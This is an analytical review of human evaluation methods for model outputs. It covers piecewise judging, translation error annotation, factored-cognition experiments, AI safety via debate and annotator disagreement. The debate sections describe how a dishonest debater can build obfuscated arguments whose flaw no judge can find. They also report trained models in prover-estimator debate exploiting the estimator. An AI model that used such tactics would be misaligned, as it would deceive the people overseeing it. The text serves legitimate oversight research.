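In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result extends beyond faithfulness. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with an answer written by physicians, and added answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They hired six other physicians through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and split them into two groups of three. Each group judged all the answers to 50 questions.

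The physicians rated each whole answer on a five-point scale for whether it was correct, addressed the question and communicated risks. In the piecewise version, they answered the same three questions about one highlighted sentence at a time, with the rest of the answer visible. They judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

This comparison is better controlled than the one in *LongEval*, because each physician judged the same 150 answers both ways. The order alternated in blocks, so neither method always came first. Physicians may still have remembered their earlier verdict when they judged an answer again.

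Bologna and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to three points before calculating agreement. They scored the piecewise verdicts both sentence by sentence and combined into one yes/no verdict per answer. In the combined verdict, one incorrect sentence made an answer incorrect, one relevant sentence made it relevant, and one sentence about risks made it count as communicating them.

The agreement figures below are Randolph's kappa. The last two columns show how often physicians repeated their earlier verdict when they rejudged six answers at the end.

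| Question | Agreement, whole answer | Agreement, piecewise (two scoring methods) | Same verdict again, whole answer | Same verdict again, piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 | 86% | 64% |
| Communicates risks? | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 | 47% | 67% |

Splitting answers into sentences raised agreement on correctness but lowered it on relevance. Agreement about risks stayed low. Judging sentence by sentence took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the whole answer, and physicians were no more confident in the results.

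The repeat judgements showed the opposite for correctness, since physicians were less consistent with themselves when they judged sentences. But with six answers per physician, the 97% is only 35 matches out of 36, and Bologna and colleagues found no statistically significant differences.

### How label balance affects the result

The rise in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because the physicians found very few incorrect sentences. The average piecewise rating for correctness, across the three sources of answers, was about 0.97 out of 1. If this means that 97% of verdicts were "correct", two physicians who gave that verdict at random 97% of the time would agree on

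$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

of the answers. A Randolph's kappa of about 0.9 also corresponds to raw agreement of about 94%. So the physicians may have agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

Randolph's kappa doesn't show this because it doesn't account for the label balance. Bologna and colleagues chose it because they think it measures agreement among experts better than the alternatives, but it can't show whether physicians agreed on which answers were wrong.

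On whole answers, the average correctness rating was 0.88 and the physicians agreed about 83% of the time. The same rough calculation puts chance agreement at 78%, or lower if some verdicts were neutral. By this estimate, whole-answer judging did at least as well as piecewise judging after correcting for chance. Splitting the answers may simply have given the physicians less to mark as wrong.

The fall in agreement on relevance could partly be the same effect in reverse. The average relevance rating was 0.85 for whole answers but 0.72 piecewise, so we would expect fewer chance agreements in the piecewise ratings. But a real fall would also make sense. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's answer also mentioned treatment. People could agree that the whole answer is relevant but disagree about the sentence on treatment. The paper's definition of relevance also includes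 addressing all the patient's concerns, which a single sentence often can't do.

Judging the answers sentence by sentence also changed their ranking. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when judged whole and 0.99 when judged by sentence, while GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98 and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer judges were biased against the physicians' answers because those answers were shorter.

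Alternatively, the whole-answer judges may have noticed omissions. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane would affect a baby if she got pregnant. Llama's answer was to stop taking the drug immediately if she became pregnant, while the physician's was to speak to a healthcare provider about alternatives. A judge might mark the physician's answer down for leaving out the instruction to stop, even though every sentence in it is true. The ratings alone are not enough to separate this effect from a bias towards longer answers.

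### Judging a sample of the pieces

Judging every piece is expensive, so both studies discarded some of the labels they had collected to estimate what would happen if annotators judged only some of the pieces.

Using half of the clauses, Krishna and colleagues got scores that had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%. With 30% or fewer, annotators varied more on the biomedical summaries than when they rated whole summaries. Each annotator had a different random half, so three annotators together covered about 88% of the clauses. Three annotators who all judged the same half would probably do worse.

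In the medical study, scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six, partly because the three sentences are among the six. We would expect a correlation of about $\sqrt{3/6} \approx 0.71$ even if sentences from the same answer were no more alike in quality than sentences from different answers.

The time saved is also uncertain. The estimate of 230 seconds for judging three sentences, about the same as for a whole answer, assumes that every sentence takes equally long. Annotators have to read and understand the material before they can judge any of it, so the first judgements take longer. In the *LongEval* test with planted errors, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses and 41 seconds overall. Halving the number of clauses therefore saves less than half of the time.

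Sampling is also bad at finding rare errors. If an eight-sentence answer contains one dangerous sentence, a random sample of six sentences includes it 75% of the time, and a sample of three only 38% of the time. This may not matter much when comparing the average quality of two systems, but it does when deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a patient.

For comparing systems, it seems best to spread ratings across many documents. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, simulated a budget of 900 ratings of translated sentences. System scores were more accurate when annotators rated three consecutive sentences per document and covered more documents. Reaching an expected rank correlation of 0.9 with the full results took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

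### Checking summaries against a list

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, applied piecewise judging to salience, which means including all and only the important information. Salience seems poorly suited to splitting, because judges can't detect that a summary has left something out by looking only at the sentences it contains.

The researchers solved this by splitting the reference summary instead. Each source article already had one, which they treated as the standard. They broke it into atomic content units, each stating roughly one fact, and Mechanical Turk workers checked whether each unit appeared in the model's summary. A summary containing three of five units scores 0.6.

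Workers from the same pool also rated whole summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 5, under three sets of instructions.

| What workers judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| The summary, without seeing the article | 0.35 |
| How well the summary covers the article | 0.22 |
| How similar the summary is to the reference | 0.27 |
| Whether each unit from the reference appears in the summary | 0.75 |

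The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since both use the reference. The difference is large, and lopsided labels can't easily explain it because alpha corrects for them. But besides splitting the task, the researchers had workers answer yes/no questions instead of choosing a point on a scale. They had also done some of the judging already by deciding which facts to list, so workers had no chance to disagree about which facts mattered.

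High agreement also doesn't show that the list contains the right things. In a comparison of four systems, workers who read the article gave GPT-3's summaries the highest average rating, but those summaries matched the fewest units. The same workers liked the reference summaries less than any system's, so they agreed well about whether summaries matched texts they didn't think were very good.

Their whole-summary ratings aren't a good standard either. In a larger comparison of 12 systems, ratings from workers who had seen the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings from workers who hadn't, and at 0.88 with summary length. Reading the article apparently made little difference to which systems people preferred. This may be the best argument for the list, because it makes workers answer the question the researchers meant to ask.

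The rule for combining the unit verdicts matters too. A longer summary has more chances to match a unit, so Liu and colleagues also calculated a version with a length penalty. If $f$ is the share of units matched, $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and $a$ controls the size of the penalty, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde{f} = f \times \exp\left(\min\left(0, \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{a}\right)\right).$$

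Summaries no longer than the reference keep their original score. Applying the penalty to the same workers' verdicts moves GSum, which wrote the longest summaries, from second to fourth place out of 12 systems, and GLOBAL, which wrote the shortest, from last to fifth. *PreSumm* (2025), which tries to predict how well systems will summarise a document, uses the score without the penalty as its gold standard.

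### Separating the method from the annotators

A well-known comparison in machine translation changed both the judging method and the judges. In 2020, WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, had collected scores from 0 to 100 for whole segments. Crowd workers rated the translations into English, and researchers and translators rated those into German. Freitag and colleagues instead had professional translators mark individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

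MQM annotators highlight each error, choose its category and rate its severity. In this version, the penalty is usually 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one, while a hopelessly garbled segment is penalized 25. Annotators could see the whole document, which matters because, as *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) suggests, some errors are only apparent across sentences.

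The resulting rankings were very different from WMT's. To see why, we need whole-segment scores from professionals, which Freitag and colleagues collected along with crowd scores on the same 0–6 scale. The table shows four of the ranked translations.

| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd, whole segments | Professionals, whole segments | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, English to German | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
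| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Human, Chinese to English | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine (THUNLP), Chinese to English | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The two professional rankings of ten English-to-German translations differ only in the order of sixth and seventh place. For Chinese to English, the only difference is that whole-segment scoring produced a tie. So most of the change in the rankings seems to come from the choice of annotators, and very little from having them mark errors.

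The professionals also had the advantage of three ratings per segment, while the crowd had one. But more crowd ratings wouldn't remove a bias that the workers share. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. That preference would explain why the crowd ranked the human paraphrase low.

Marking errors could still help to separate systems of similar quality. As evidence, the paper cites two Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the whole-segment scale. Under MQM, the gap was 0.29 points according to the paper's table, or 0.19 according to its text. But the two scales have different ranges. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gaps are about 9% on the whole-segment scale and 12% under MQM, a much smaller difference than the raw numbers suggest.

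For individual segments, the professionals' scores under the two methods had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so the choice of method matters more for judging a particular translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that whole-segment scores from professionals are probably enough for a competition like WMT.

### Marking errors before scoring the whole

Error Span Annotation combines piecewise and whole-answer judging. Annotators mark each error as major or minor, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. They don't categorise the errors, so they need less training than MQM annotators.

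In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared their new method with their own rerun of MQM on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator, using WMT's official MQM ratings as the standard. Both methods put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as the official ratings. The median time per segment, averaged across annotators, was 34 seconds for the new method and 49 for MQM.

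The most informative comparison, by Kocmi and colleagues, is between two scores from the same annotators. One is the overall score they gave, and the other is calculated from the errors they marked, with 5 points off for a major error and 1 for a minor one. In the first of two annotator groups, the overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.227 with the official MQM ratings for individual segments, compared with 0.170 for the error-based scores. In the second group, the correlations were 0.250 and 0.236.

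The same people judged the same texts at the same time, so differences between annotators can't explain this gap. The gap is also surprising because the official ratings come from counting errors, so we might expect error counts to predict them.

The overall score may have done better partly because people left many errors unmarked. The first group marked 0.45 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 in the official ratings, so many segments had no marks to distinguish them. The second group marked 1.00, and the overall score had a smaller advantage there. Error counts can also be misleading when people do mark the errors. In one example, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. This also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the annotator marked one mistake twice.

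Another test supports the idea that people notice more than they mark. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the nonsense 56% of the time, but they scored the original translation above the damaged one 86% of the time. If they had guessed which translation was better whenever they left the nonsense unmarked, they would have scored the original higher about 78% of the time. MQM annotators marked the nonsense more often (76%) but scored the original above the damaged one less often (78%).

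The agreement figures are less clear. Kocmi and colleagues say their method had higher agreement than MQM on every measure, but their table shows that when annotators repeated the work two months later, the rank correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.149 for the new method and 0.207 for MQM. The first figure is also lower than the correlation between different annotators using the new method (0.254), and it would be odd if people really agreed with others more than with themselves. The agreement figure for different MQM annotators is also unfair to MQM, because it compares the researchers' rerun with official ratings made with different software.

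Agreement on error marks is harder to measure than agreement on ready-made pieces. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that annotators decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. Kocmi and colleagues counted two marks as matching if they overlapped by even one character. Even by this rule, MQM annotators who redid their own work matched their earlier marks only 29% of the time.

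WMT later used Error Span Annotation in its 2024 competition. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators did the marking, although Kocmi and colleagues designed the method for bilingual speakers too.

### Local evidence and missing information

Bologna and colleagues suggest that splitting an answer helps when judges can check each piece by itself, as with factual correctness, but works less well when the quality being judged depends on several pieces or on something missing. Their results for relevance fit this explanation, but the other evidence is mixed.

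Piecewise judging requires each claim to be confined to a small part of the output, but the evidence for that claim may be scattered across the source document. Almost all of the *LongEval* annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source document. Highlighting the sentences most likely to support each clause didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at 92–93%.

Risk disclosure is a more direct problem for the explanation. Splitting should have lowered agreement here, because the main failing is an omission, but agreement stayed about the same or rose, probably because splitting changed the question. Raters judged whether each sentence mentioned a risk, which is fairly easy, rather than whether the whole answer left out an important one. Under the rule for combining verdicts, an answer about Accutane would pass if it mentioned dry skin but left out birth defects.

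Judges can agree about omissions, but this seems to depend on having something definite to compare the output with. The list of content units turned each possible omission into a yes/no question, and agreement (alpha) was 0.75. Translators can use the source text in a similar way, and Error Span Annotation includes a tag for missing content.

A list of important risks for each question might therefore help with medical answers, and Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists. But someone would have to write the lists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have written different content units from theirs. Physicians who disagree about whether an answer covers the important risks might also disagree about which risks to list.

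## Experiments in which judges see only one step of an argument

Judging a document piece by piece saves little reading if every annotator still needs the whole document, as most of the *LongEval* annotators felt they did. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people who each see only a small part of a problem can together judge something none of them has read in full. If this is true, people could check work that is too long for any one person, such as a large body of code, or too hard, such as an argument in a field they don't know.

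The hypothesis depends on the nature of arguments as well as on people's abilities. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe it as the idea that much of what a model knows has a supporting argument whose individual steps a person could understand, even if the whole argument is enormous. Jacovi and colleagues were less optimistic about single steps when they built REVEAL, and showed annotators the whole chain when asking about logic.

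### Judging film reviews without reading them

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, tested factored cognition on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The same expert then built an argument for the claim from quotations in the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

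One of the published arguments is about a film that China had banned. The main claim is that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world anyway. It has four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
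4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This argument has five steps. In one, a judge sees the main claim and the subclaims, assumes that the subclaims are true, and rates how likely the main claim is. In each of the other four, a judge sees one subclaim with its quotations and rates how likely the subclaim is. Judges also see the rebuttals, but never the review or the other steps.

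Every claim had three versions, which differed in how much of the argument there was to judge.

| Version | What a judge sees | Steps per argument | Ratings collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The main claim alone | 1 | 826 |
| Depth 1 | The main claim, with quotations for and against it | 1 | 344 |
| Depth 2 | One step of an argument with subclaims | 4.2 on average | 1,552 |

At least four people rated each step from 0% to 100%. The researchers combined the ratings by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the combined rating was above a threshold, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

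### How often the verdicts were right

The depth-0 judges had nothing to base their ratings on, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. So judges at the other depths couldn't have done well just by knowing about films.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth its researchers looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

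| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The depth-2 judges accepted only one false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

These figures overstate performance because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is roughly the lowest rating anyone gave. An average argument had about 32 ratings, and a single rating below about 23% could make it fail. Under this rule, collecting more ratings makes an argument more likely to fail, and some steps had more ratings than others.

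A less extreme setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 8 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 59%. (The 8 comes from the reported accuracy figures, but the study's text gives 9.) Someone guessing at random would do at least this well about one time in eight.

There is better evidence that the judges could partly tell arguments for false claims from arguments for true ones. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its ratings, nine of the arguments for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with only one of the arguments for true claims. Accuracy at depths 1 and 2 was also better than chance over a range of settings, although settings with both high accuracy and few false acceptances were rare. The main difficulty was that judges gave very different ratings to the same step. They were also too trusting, with average ratings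 mostly above 50% even for false claims.

The experiment didn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. This matters because factored cognition is supposed to work by adding steps. Judges of the main claim even had a slight advantage at depth 2, because they could see up to 600 characters of evidence and rebuttals, compared with 400 at depth 1.

### What the judges couldn't see

The claim about the Chinese film was false because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history, not its politics. The fourth subclaim covers only the film's spread, so the argument never supports the part about the political statement. Judges overlooked this gap, perhaps because the other subclaims were all about politics. The expert writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out either, because there was no sentence to quote.

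Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the full review would have realised that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

A careful judge could have spotted the gap in the argument about the Chinese film from the text shown, but the judges who saw the argument about the activists needed evidence from a part of the review that was hidden from them.

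Hiding context also led judges to reject true claims. One review described a woman's miserable encounters with strangers in a way that made clear the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence showed this. Ought found that indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 wrongly rejected claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8.

The researchers thought that larger arguments and rebuttals written in the expert's own words would help, but they hadn't tried either. They also listed several reasons for caution:

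- The experts were employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they picked claims that suited depth-2 arguments.
- The claims were only a small inferential step away from the text, so the results may not apply to harder reasoning.
- Many participants judged several steps of the same argument. The researchers excluded ratings from people who said that they had seen too much, but couldn't be sure of catching everyone.
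- The instructions changed slightly while the ratings were coming in.

The experiment also had no group that judged whole depth-2 arguments, so it can't show whether judges lost accuracy by seeing only one step at a time, or how much.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the film experiment, someone who had read the review could identify the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found arguments whose mistakes even the experts couldn't identify. They were testing debate, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person picks the winner.

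In the recursive form of debate, one side breaks its answer into subclaims, and the debaters choose one to argue about. They keep breaking that subclaim down until they reach something that a person can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models arguing over a large change to some software. The argument might end with the question of which version of a library is in use, which the judge could settle without understanding the rest of the code. This takes less human effort than judging every step, but it works only if the honest debater knows which subclaim to attack.

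Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. Their first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly. These judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. Barnes and Christiano also changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words.

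This still left what the researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the error was.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, a computer can quickly prove that a huge number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't identify it without finding a factor, which may be practically impossible.

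There is a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a related statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither side can settle. The debater then claims both of these:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false. The debater can defend each by the same method, which gives four claims of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

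### Why more step judges don't help

A requester could use more judges to check more steps, but 100 random checks of those 1,024 claims would have only about a 10% chance of including the false one, and the debater can halve that chance with one more round. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that checking every endpoint takes $q^d$ judgements when there are $q$ subclaims at each of $d$ levels. Ten subclaims at each of four levels would need 10,000. If judges wrongly flagged even 1% of sound steps, they would raise about 100 false alarms for one real mistake.

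The requester could instead have more people vote on each step. That would reduce careless errors, but it wouldn't help with a step that the experts can't settle.

Rejecting all long arguments would block the dishonest debater, but it would also block honest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments. Each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and an error in any one of many claims could ruin the conclusion. The dishonest debater could insist that there was a mistake somewhere. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step. It is hard to imagine the people who rated the film arguments reaching that level of confidence.

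So they would trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a mistake, or sturdy enough to survive a few mistakes. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either type of argument.

It isn't clear how often this problem would come up in practice. The researchers gave example arguments but didn't measure a failure rate, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

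### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply is a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two AI systems the prover and the estimator. A simplified version works like this:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, including how the subclaims depend on one another.
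3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover wins points if they show that the old probability was wrong in the predicted direction, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

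Suppose the prover gives ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent would have to pick one and would usually pick wrong. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that they can't all be true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for some subclaim, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

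$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. So the dishonest prover can't gain from hiding the mistake if it doesn't know where the mistake is either. If the estimator gives true subclaims unfairly low probabilities, an honest prover can bet against those probabilities and win.

The proof that an honest prover can win requires two main assumptions. One is that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

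$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\epsilon,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are. If an argument instead needs all of its ten steps to be right, a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so $\rho = 10$.

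According to the theory, developers need on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful training signal. With four levels ($d = 4$), that is about 256 debates when $\rho = 4$. If an argument needs all ten subclaims at every level, it takes about 10,000 debates, as many as it would take to check every endpoint.

If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. But this means the protocol doesn't help with correct arguments like the long physics ones, where many steps all have to be right. The researchers suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, and debate could be used for questions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

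Other gaps remain between the theory and a working system. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof that a good estimator exists uses a method nobody could run, because it requires already knowing the true answers. The guarantee concerns average results over many questions, so it doesn't show that any particular verdict is right. The theory also treats the final human judgement as correct, which the film experiment gives some reason to doubt. The July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from how that preprint defined stability.

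### Tests since 2025

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with trained models. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information, instead of learning to be honest. This doesn't contradict the theory, which describes the best strategies but not whether training will find them.

No published study seems to have tested prover-estimator debate with human judges. Recent human experiments have used simpler protocols, with mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found no overall advantage for either of the two protocols they tested, though they caution against applying this result to others. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts towards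 the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read two AI systems debating them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI didn't help. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges also read whole debates. These had three turns of up to 100 words per side, which left little room for long arguments in which a mistake is hard to find.

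## Why annotators disagree about model outputs

In Ought's film experiment, judges often gave very different ratings to the same step of an argument. Nobody could tell from the ratings alone which judges had made mistakes and which had interpreted the quotations differently. Researchers can learn more by collecting many labels for each item, asking annotators for their reasons, or having the same annotators label the item again later.

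Some of the most careful studies of this kind use natural language inference. Annotators read one sentence, the premise, and say whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). This task is close to checking a model's claim against a source.

### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 Mechanical Turk workers judge each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people disagree only because of slips, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. To test this, the researchers fitted two models to each pair's ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings.

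For most pairs, a single curve was enough, but for 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The extra curves generally improved the predictions. In one pair, for example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

Careless work doesn't easily explain this result, because workers who moved the slider at random would do so on every pair, which should have produced a second cluster almost everywhere. A misreading shared by several workers is harder to rule out, because it would affect only certain pairs and would also appear in the held-back ratings. Some pairs may also have needed two curves only because their ratings were lopsided, rather than because workers split into two groups.

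Annotators disagreed more when they had more context. In a follow-up, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had people compare two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. People largely agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some thought it ruled out picnicking and others that it left the question open. Longer texts are more tiring, which could increase the variance by itself. Even so, splitting a task by hiding context is risky, because annotators may agree more by all falling back on the same default reading, which may not be the right one.

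In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) went further and collected 100 labels per item for the ChaosNLI dataset. For about 3,100 of the items, which came from two older datasets, only three of the original five annotators had chosen the most common label. With 100 labels, the most common label changed for 25% of these items from one dataset and 32% from the other. Here are two of the items, slightly shortened.

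| Premise | Hypothesis | Original five labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | The woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |

The original votes are identical, but the parachute sentence divides people evenly while almost everyone agrees about the headphones.

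Small samples could account for most of the changed winners. Suppose people choose between two labels, a share $p$ of them prefers the more popular label, and the remaining share $q$ prefers the other. The probability that a 3–2 vote has picked the less popular label is

$$\frac{10\,p^2q^3}{10\,p^3q^2 + 10\,p^2q^3} = q.$$

If 30% of people hold the minority view on each item, that view will win 30% of the 3–2 votes even if nobody makes a mistake.

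A hundred labels are much more stable. When a separate group of 100 people relabelled 200 items from each of the two datasets, their most common label matched the first group's for 94% of the items in one dataset and 86% in the other. Nie and colleagues also compared the two groups' full distributions of labels using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The average distance was 0.06 to 0.07. Two random samples of 100 from the same population would differ by roughly 0.04 to 0.08, so the groups disagreed hardly more than chance would predict. Both groups came from Mechanical Turk, though, and the distribution might differ in other populations.

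Nie and colleagues couldn't use agreement to check work quality, since disagreement was what they wanted to measure. Their gold questions were items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed. Workers' accuracy on these levelled off at about 92%, which gives a rough idea of how often workers slip. The seven people who thought the woman was listening to music may all have slipped, but slips at this rate can't produce a 50–50 split.

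### Asking for reasons, and asking again

Counting labels can show that an item divides people, but not whether both sides have a good reason. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to find out for 500 of the ChaosNLI items:

1. Four annotators independently gave each item one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each item, without names. They said whether each reason made sense for its label, including their own.
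3. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it no longer accepted their own reason.

In one example, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint (an advertising insert), and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The table paraphrases the reasons and shows who accepted them in the second round.

| Label | Reason | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
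|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 5 dollars for a newspaper | No | No | No | No (own reason) |
| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes (own reason) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral | The text gives no maximum price | Yes | Yes | Yes (own reason) | Yes |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | No (own reason) | Yes | Yes |

Annotator 4 had probably misread the passage. Annotator 2 had probably overlooked that a minimum of 5 cents doesn't rule out a price of $5. Both withdrew their labels, so only "neutral" remains. An ambiguous sentence could equally have produced the first round's 2–1–1 split.

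Annotators 3 and 4 accepted the reason for "contradiction" even though the annotator who wrote it didn't. If the rule had relied on the other annotators' votes, it would have kept the label. Finding someone else's reason plausible is easier than arriving at it independently, so asking whether a reason "makes sense" may be too lenient a test.

Across the dataset, annotators withdrew 221 of their 1,933 reasons, and 129 of 878 labels were no longer supported by any of the annotators who had given them. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. So some of the variation came from mistakes, even on items chosen for their disagreement, but more of it remained after annotators took a second look.

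Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own labels, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. The 0.69 isn't very informative, because removing labels that others reject is bound to raise agreement.

A second look identifies labels that annotators no longer defend, which are not always the wrong ones. The annotators could see how many reasons supported each label, so someone who was outnumbered might have withdrawn a good one. If Carla were the only person to object to the egg argument, for example, she might decide that she had missed something. And if all four annotators shared a misreading, they could all stand by it.

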